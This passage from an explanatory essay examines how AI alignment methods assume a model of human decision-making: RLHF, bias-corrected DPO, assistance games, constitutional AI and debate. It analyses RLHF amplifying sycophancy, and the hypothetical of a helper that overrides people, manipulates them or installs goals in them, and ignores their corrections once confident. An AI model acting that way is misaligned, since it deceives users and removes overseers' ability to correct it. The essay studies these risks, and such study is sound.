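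Ideas about good reasoning vary too. In 2001, Richard Nisbett and colleagues reviewed research contrasting more analytic thought in the West with more holistic thought in East Asia. In one study, American and Chinese students saw pairs of research findings that seemed to contradict each other. Compared with people who saw only one finding, the Americans were more confident in the more plausible finding, and the Chinese students gave more credit to the less plausible one. Neither response is easy to defend, so an overseer that took either group as its standard of rationality would adopt that group's error.

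*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) examined moral judgment in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. Its 322 participants heard stories about someone who hit a person, stole a bag, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate or the person had a motive for it, and in others it was an accident or the person had a reason to avoid it. On a five-point scale, intent multiplied the odds of a judgment one point harsher by about five overall. The factor was 20 for theft but only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent had no significant overall effect among the Himba in Namibia or on the island of Yasawa in Fiji.

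Almost every society was much more lenient toward someone who hit an attacker, or who hit someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. But the societies disagreed about a man who hit someone because he mistook a playful scuffle for a real fight. People in Los Angeles treated his false belief as a strong excuse, while people in Yasawa didn't excuse him for it.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that these answers were comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), on the website Cognition and Culture, he pointed out that the Yasawans gave similar answers near the middle of the scale to every story about intent. They may have thought this was the proper way to answer. Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories could explain some or even all of the variation. But Sperber's explanation can't be complete,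 because the Yasawans did distinguish self-defense and necessity from other reasons for hitting someone.

Even if the answers are comparable, they are about blame. A Yasawan might recognize that the man misjudged the scuffle and still think he deserves punishment. Barrett and colleagues therefore provide better evidence of disagreement between societies about how much a mistake matters than about what counts as one. An overseer trying to learn what the man wanted could use a shared understanding of his mistake without deciding whether he should be punished.

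### Could everyone be wrong?

If people in every society agreed about someone's goal, their agreement would narrow the choice between planners in a way that shared patterns of choice can't, because it would include a judgment about which actions were mistakes. It would almost certainly rule out the degenerate pairs. But it would show only that people use the same assumptions, which could lead them all to the same wrong answer.

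Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that ordinary judgment had missed them. Before psychologists ran the experiments, someone who saw a shopper pay more for chocolates after thinking of a high number would probably have concluded that the shopper liked chocolate, and observers in every country could have made the same mistake.

One reason to trust shared judgments is that people get a lot of practice at reading each other. Someone who keeps misreading their friends will give unwelcome presents and offer the wrong kind of help, and the friends will often let them know. This feedback is useful, but it consists of words and behavior, which the person interprets with the same assumptions as before. It also works best for errors that the friends themselves notice. A friend who wrongly believes that they want to go running will thank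 someone for helping them do it, which reinforces the mistake.

Dennett held that wanting something just means being open to a certain kind of interpretation. If he was right, careful interpreters who all agree about what a person wants could hardly be mistaken. But the overseer would still have no answer where careful interpreters disagree, as they do about the lawyer.

### What evolution was selecting for

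If people share biases and assumptions because they share an evolutionary history, that history might explain which behaviors are mistakes. Some researchers study whether apparent biases are the best use of limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann consider extending this idea to the environments where humans evolved. Many biases might be sensible there, and the overseer could then infer which planners to expect. But Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

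An overseer that took reproductive success as the reward function would treat contraception as a mistake and try to talk people out of it. It would probably object less to the sleepy runner, unless morning runs improved the runner's chances of reproducing.

The overseer could instead use evolution only to understand the planner, and learn the goals some other way. Suppose that, for our ancestors, any reward they put off had a 16% chance of never arriving, however short the delay. They would then have been right to value every delayed reward at 84% of its full value. The benefits of a run are more reliable than that, so the person who still discounts them by 16% is applying an old rule in an environment it doesn't fit, and staying in bed looks like a mistake.

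But evolution could have produced the same behavior by giving people a stronger desire for immediate comfort, in which case the person in bed is getting something they want. Our ancestors would have made the same choices and left the same number of descendants either way. Natural selection acts on behavior, the same thing the overseer observes, so knowing why a behavior spread doesn't reveal whether it comes from a desire or a bias.

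## Which assumptions do AI alignment methods rely on?

Every alignment method that learns from people treats something they do as evidence of what they want. It therefore assumes a planner, meaning a model of how people's goals lead to their behavior, even if its designers never stated one. The table lists what each main method learns from, the planner it assumes, and the premise used to select one goal from the many that would fit the evidence.

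| Method | Data | Assumed planner | What breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Votes between pairs of AI answers | Raters pick the better answer more often, with random errors | Whatever raters favor counts as quality |
| Ratings corrected for bias | The same votes, plus a feature that someone has named as a bias | The same, plus a constant pull toward that feature | A decision about how often the feature should appear |
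| Corrections and off switches | What people change or stop | Boltzmann rationality | Whatever people intervene to get is better |
| Assistance games | What a person does while a helper works with them | Whatever model the designer supplies, often near-rationality | That model |
| Written principles with AI feedback | Rules, and an AI system's comparisons of answers | The authors wrote what they meant | The rules and the AI system's reading of them |
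| AI-assisted judging | Human verdicts after hearing AI arguments | People recognize an error once someone points it out | The judge's view of which points matter |
| A language model's picture of people | Human writing | Whatever the model learned from that writing | The interpretations that are common in it |

### From votes to a reward function

Developers train most chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. They first train a language model to imitate good answers. Human raters then compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts which one the raters prefer. Finally, the language model learns to write answers that score well.

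*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that it is always good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second, but the vote doesn't show whether the reason was its accuracy, caution or length.

To turn votes into scores, developers usually use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

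P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1, so it treats raters' errors as random.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the user and raters pick it 70% of the time. The true difference in reward is 0. The reward model instead learns a difference of

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

The standard error of this estimate is about 0.22 with 100 votes and about 0.02 with 10,000, so collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the developer more certain of the wrong number. The overseer that watched someone turn off their alarm for twenty mornings likewise became more certain of a wrong conclusion.

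Training can also magnify the error. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(answer) ∝ π_original(answer) × exp(r(answer) / τ).

Suppose the original model wrote the flattering answer and the plain one equally often, and raters choose the flattering one 70% of the time. With τ = 1, the trained model also writes the flattering one 70% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it writes the flattering one about 4,800 times for every plain one, even though the raters' preference is only moderate.

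*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) rearranges this equation so that the language model can learn from the votes without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it also treats the taste for flattery as quality.

The Bradley-Terry model also fixes how noisy the votes are. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the noise differ between answers, because people disagree more about some answers than others. They prove that comparisons alone then can't determine the scale of the reward, the same ambiguity that arises with β in the Boltzmann formula. The scale matters here because it affects how much weight the reward has relative to the penalty.

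Fang and colleagues fix the scale by also asking whether each answer clears a low and a high threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer clears the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Under their model, its average reward and noise level are both 1. But in the experiments, the threshold labels came from other reward models or language models acting as judges, so any bias in those models would carry over to the estimates.

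### A bias that every rater shares

If raters differ in how much they like flattery, a developer might hope to detect the bias by comparing them. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, show how far this can go. They assume that rater k adds a constant θₖ to the reward of any answer that has a particular feature, such as flattery:

perceived reward = r(answer) + θₖ, if the answer has the feature.

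Suppose one rater picks the flattering answer 70% of the time and another picks it 80% of the time, when the answers are otherwise equally good. Their preferences for flattery, in log-odds, are 0.85 and 1.39. Flattery may add nothing to an answer, in which case both raters are biased, or it may add 0.85, in which case the first rater is right and the second overrates it by 0.54. The votes fit both explanations equally well, because adding any number to the reward for flattery and subtracting it from every rater's bias θₖ doesn't change the probability of any vote.

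Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine the differences between raters but not their average bias, if enough raters judge the same pairs. The language model can learn only the average bias, because it isn't given information about who cast each vote. It therefore can't represent how one rater differs from the others, but it learns a preference that all raters share as if it were a property of good answers.

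To test this, the researchers signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. They simulated 60 raters who, on average, favored women's names and Black names. The original models signed with each group of names about equally often. After DPO, the favored groups had 96% to 99% of the probability. The new method, which estimates the raters' bias along with the quality of the answers, removed 81% to 95% of that shift. An existing method that gives more weight to groups of raters whose votes the model fits poorly removed at most 18%.

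The researchers also used votes from 227 real people, who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words), and the correction removed about half the increase. It is hard to say whether half was the right amount, because longer answers are sometimes better.

The correction requires a developer to make two decisions that can't be inferred from the votes. First, the developer names the feature to correct, and any bias they don't name stays in the model. Second, they decide how often the feature should appear. By default, the method keeps the original model's rate, including any bias that model already had, but a developer could instead aim for a rate of one half. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice "a normative decision". They suggest that judgments from a few raters known to be unbiased could settle it, but the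 developer would first have to identify those raters.

### When agreement becomes flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how a bias in the votes changes what a model tells its users. By *sycophancy* they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. Let p be the probability that the original model agrees, and let the gap be the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When training changes the model only slightly,

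change in the probability of agreeing ≈ p(1 − p) × gap / τ.

With a gap of 0.85 and τ = 10, a model that agreed half the time becomes about 2 percentage points more likely to agree, while one that agreed 2% of the time changes by less than 0.2 points. A model that is already confident of the facts is therefore fairly safe, at least under light training.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a positive gap, because the gap depends on the average log odds of their votes. Suppose one agreeing answer competes with ten corrections. It beats nine of them 60% of the time, but beats the tenth, which is unusually clear, only 1% of the time. The average log odds are

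(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09,

so the reward model slightly favors correction. One excellent correction can outweigh nine mediocre ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average in roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

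They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common for prompts with a positive gap and less common for the others. So optimizing for human ratings made the model more truthful on most of these prompts and less truthful on a large minority.

Raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions. They propose subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and a way to know that the belief is false. This is feasible for a question about geography, but if a user says they love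 running at six in the morning, a developer can't look up whether agreeing with them would be flattery.

### Votes that count for less

Instead of correcting a bias across all votes, a developer could give less weight to the votes that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this by giving each vote its own β. A language model reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

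β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k is how sharply it falls. Suppose three raters fall for the gambler's fallacy and a fourth doesn't. The reward model will still prefer the correct answer if the fourth vote has more than three times the β of each of the others.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, with simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Training raised the model's accuracy from 42.4% to 67.6%. Training on the same votes with a fixed β resulted in accuracy below 2%.

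The gain depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. Compared with a fixed β, the model gained over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four where the judge did little better than guess. For some biases, the judge also tended to call the correct answer the biased one, which is the same sign flip described earlier. Resolving it required people who knew the right answers, so the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the judge's verdicts.

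All the test questions had a correct answer, or at least a standard for judging which answer was least biased. The method is promising for errors that psychologists already agree on. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism. This risk grows where there is no agreed answer.

### Votes that rest on a false belief

A rater can also want the right thing but be wrong about how to get it. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds will vote for the answer that recommends them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this vote counts as a preference for antibiotics, although the rater only wants people to get well.

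*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested this kind of error in a randomized trial with 211 people. Participants learned how movement worked in a simple grid world, then received written instructions that changed their understanding of it. Their feedback depended partly on how they thought the world worked, whether they compared two routes, corrected a route or used an off switch.

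Using several kinds of feedback therefore doesn't remove the error, particularly if the overseer interprets them all with the same planner. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, treats demonstrations and off-switch presses as Boltzmann choices, and treats corrections as evidence that the corrected route is better. If someone stops a robot because they wrongly think it is about to fall, the overseer concludes that the person dislikes the route. If the person also redraws the route to avoid the fall, the overseer becomes more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

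False beliefs are easier to correct than a taste for flattery, because the overseer can ask raters what they expect to happen and compare their answers with the facts. Kőszegi and Rabin used bets in much the same way to reveal the gambler's fallacy.

### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the best-known example of what researchers now call an assistance game. In this game, a person and a helper receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The helper can watch, ask questions and act. The helper's uncertainty about the goal often gives it a reason to let the person correct it, which a machine with a fixed goal may lack.

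How strong that reason is depends on the planner. Suppose the helper thinks that getting someone out of bed is worth +1 to them with probability p, where p is more than one half, and −1 otherwise. It can get them up without asking, which has an expected value of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Or it can ask and do as they say. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking has an expected value of

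p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

The helper should ask the person and defer to the answer only if the person's chance of being wrong, e, is less than its own, 1 − p. A helper that is 60% sure should defer to someone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but that limit falls to 10% for a helper that is 90% sure.

In the alarm example, a helper that assumes the person is nearly rational will ask at six in the morning whether they want to get up, hear "no" and leave them in bed. A helper that assumes they are present-biased will expect a "no" whatever they really want, so it has no reason to ask. The assistance game must already contain a model of the person, so it doesn't determine which model is right. Changing that model can change whether the same uncertain helper defers to the person or overrides them.

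### Why a helper might override the person

Armstrong and Mindermann extend this argument in an appendix to their paper, where they consider a helper that can change what a person does by any means, from manipulative advertising to drugs or brain surgery. Its only aim is to maximize the person's reward function.

Suppose a person's choices earn them 7 units by their true reward function, while perfect choices would earn 10. A helper that could make them pursue their own goals perfectly would gain 3 units. Other researchers had argued that a robot serving human preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by the same argument, such a robot "would take control away from an irrational human."

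A rational person isn't safe either. Suppose the helper gives a 1% probability to the idea that a goal it has installed in someone would count as what they really want. It can then look for a goal that is very easy to satisfy. If satisfying it is worth 100 units and costs the person only 0.5 of the 10 units they would otherwise have had, the expected value of installing it is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4,

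which is more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a very large reward outweighs a very small probability.

Accounting for people's desire to run their own lives requires another assumption about what they want, because the helper must know that they value their independence, and roughly how much. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their model leaves out ideas like mental integrity and self-determination, which a correct reward function would arguably include. In the first example, the helper should leave the person alone if losing control lowers their reward by more than 3 units.

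The second example is harder to fix this way, because the helper can look for a goal that is worth even more. A designer could cap the size of rewards, or rule that goals installed by the helper never count. But a strict version of that rule would also exclude interests that people developed because a helper introduced them to something new, and many people would be glad to have those interests.

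The argument assumes a helper with great power over people and no rule against using it, so it doesn't describe current chatbots. But it shows that uncertainty about the goal is not enough to make a helper defer. The designer must also assume something about how far people are entitled to make their own mistakes.

### Written principles

Developers can avoid some of the raters' biases by writing down what they want. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, in which a language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. An AI system then compares pairs of answers using these principles, and its choices replace human votes about which answer is less harmful. Human votes still determined which answers were more helpful.

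Shapira and colleagues see their results as evidence for explicit rules and AI oversight, since these need not inherit the raters' biases. Suppose one rule says that agreeing with the user doesn't make an answer better. If two answers were equally good, an AI judge that followed the rule perfectly would pick the flattering one 50% of the time, and the reward gap would be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. But the judge may have learned its habits from human votes. If it still picked the flattering answer 60% of the time, the gap would be 0.41, about half the gap that the human raters produced.

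A big advantage of written principles is that anyone can read and dispute them, whereas the assumptions in a set of votes are hidden. But principles have to be general, and they can conflict. "Respect people's choices" and "support people's long-term well-being" both sound reasonable, but a friend at the door at ten to six would act differently under each. The AI judge will decide which principle takes priority if the people who wrote them haven't.

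Treating the rules as a statement of what their writers want also assumes a planner for the writers, in which they foresaw the relevant situations and described their wishes correctly. People writing a short list of principles probably didn't consider situations such as the use of alarm clocks.

### AI-assisted judging

Another approach keeps the human judge but provides better information. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a person, who then decides which one gave the more truthful and useful information. They hoped it would be harder to tell a lie than to refute one. The method assumes that people who would miss an error on their own will recognize it when a debater points it out.

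There is some evidence for this when the question has a factual answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. People answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate between language models that had read the story, compared with 60% without the debate.

It is less clear what a debate could add in the alarm example. One debater could truthfully point to the Sunday sign-ups and the other to the Monday lie-ins, and the judge would still have to decide which behavior reflects what the person wants. A debate might bring out a forgotten fact, such as that the person slept for three hours, and this could well settle a particular case. But if the judge knows all the facts and lacks a standard for what counts as a mistake, the debaters can only offer competing standards.

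### Using a language model's picture of people

A language model can suggest what someone probably wants without any of these procedures. Training on human writing gives it something that can serve as P(p), the overseer's prior over planners, and it will give the degenerate pairs very low probability. It is probably a much better starting point than a preference for short programs, but it helps with ordinary cases only if it represents people accurately.

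Recent studies have mostly tested models' own choices, which is weaker evidence. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models a set of 140,000 choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Every model chose the better product more often when the purchase was a treat, as people do.

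The researchers were testing the theory that people spend more on treats because treating themselves makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. Someone who used these models to stand in for shoppers might therefore correctly predict that people spend more on treats, but be wrong about how they would respond to a price rise.

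Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how models respond to uninformative evidence about people's choices. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024, about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Someone with no favorite currency would also choose the larger amount. Yet the models tended to favor Tenits in their own choices afterward, copying a preference that people's choices hadn't revealed.

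*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering follow the rules of rational choice more consistently than models which don't. But they still differ from people in important ways, such as showing the reverse of the human pattern in the coffee-mug experiment. So a model that makes better decisions isn't necessarily better at imitating human ones.

The most direct test is an older one from *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models' predictions with a large set of real human decisions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, gave the option with the higher average payoff more often than people really choose it, both when predicting someone's choice and when simulating it. *Position* (2026), which argues for more behavioral testing of AI systems, still cites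 this finding, but current models may well do better.

The same study found that when language models used people's choices to infer what those people wanted, the inferences closely matched those of human observers. A language model may therefore miss the same things as the cost-and-reward reasoning in the previous section.

The question an overseer asks could matter a great deal. Asking "What does this person want?" could lead to a different answer than asking "Which of this person's choices were mistakes?" In the study that gave each vote its own β, ChatGPT 5.2 identified the more biased of two answers 98% of the time on one set of 205 questions. These were different models and tasks, but the results suggest that a model can recognize a bias when asked to look for it and still underestimate that bias when predicting behavior.

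### Is an adequate picture enough?

Some alignment researchers reply that an AI system doesn't need to know anyone's exact reward function. It could start with an adequate understanding of what people want, act on that, and learn more as they correct it. A system that knows people don't want to be injured, robbed or lied to will avoid most disasters, even if it never learns whether a particular person wants to go running.

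A modern language model starts with many assumptions about the planner, which is a good reason to doubt that Theorem 1 makes alignment impossible. The same action is also often best under several plausible goals, so the helper doesn't need to choose between them.

But the reply holds only if people notice mistakes before much damage is done. Suppose a helper wrongly cancels someone's runs, and the person loses 5 units a week as a result. If they have a 20% chance each week of noticing and objecting, the mistake will last five weeks on average and they will lose 25 units. If the chance is 1%, it will last 100 weeks on average and they will lose 500. If the person has the same misconception as the helper, they may never object.

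RLHF corrects AI systems by having people vote against answers they dislike. This removes many bad answers, but it can fail by making flattery more common, because the people voting enjoy being flattered.

An adequate picture also has to stay adequate as the system gets better at pursuing it. With the same reward function and a reward gap of 0.85, the language model flattered its users 70% of the time under a strong penalty and almost always under a weak one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* reports more generally that, in many reasonable settings, no worst-case guarantee of safety is possible for a system that optimizes a learned reward. The worst case may be rare, and a developer can reduce the risk by optimizing less, which works partly by keeping the system closer to the behavior it started with.

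The system must also keep accepting corrections as it becomes more confident. The helper that was 90% sure ignored objections from anyone who was wrong more than 10% of the time. A designer could require it to obey certain objections however rational it estimates the person to be. It would then sometimes obey mistaken objections, which many of us would accept in order to keep control.

Even then, the helper needs to know which objections to obey. Suppose it knocks on the door at ten to six, the person tells it to go away and never come back, and that evening they ask why it gave up so easily. These two corrections conflict. If the helper follows the latest one, it will knock again next time and be told to leave again. If people can bind themselves in advance, it should keep knocking, but if they can refuse help at any moment, it should leave. The designer has to choose one of these rules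 before the helper can learn from corrections.
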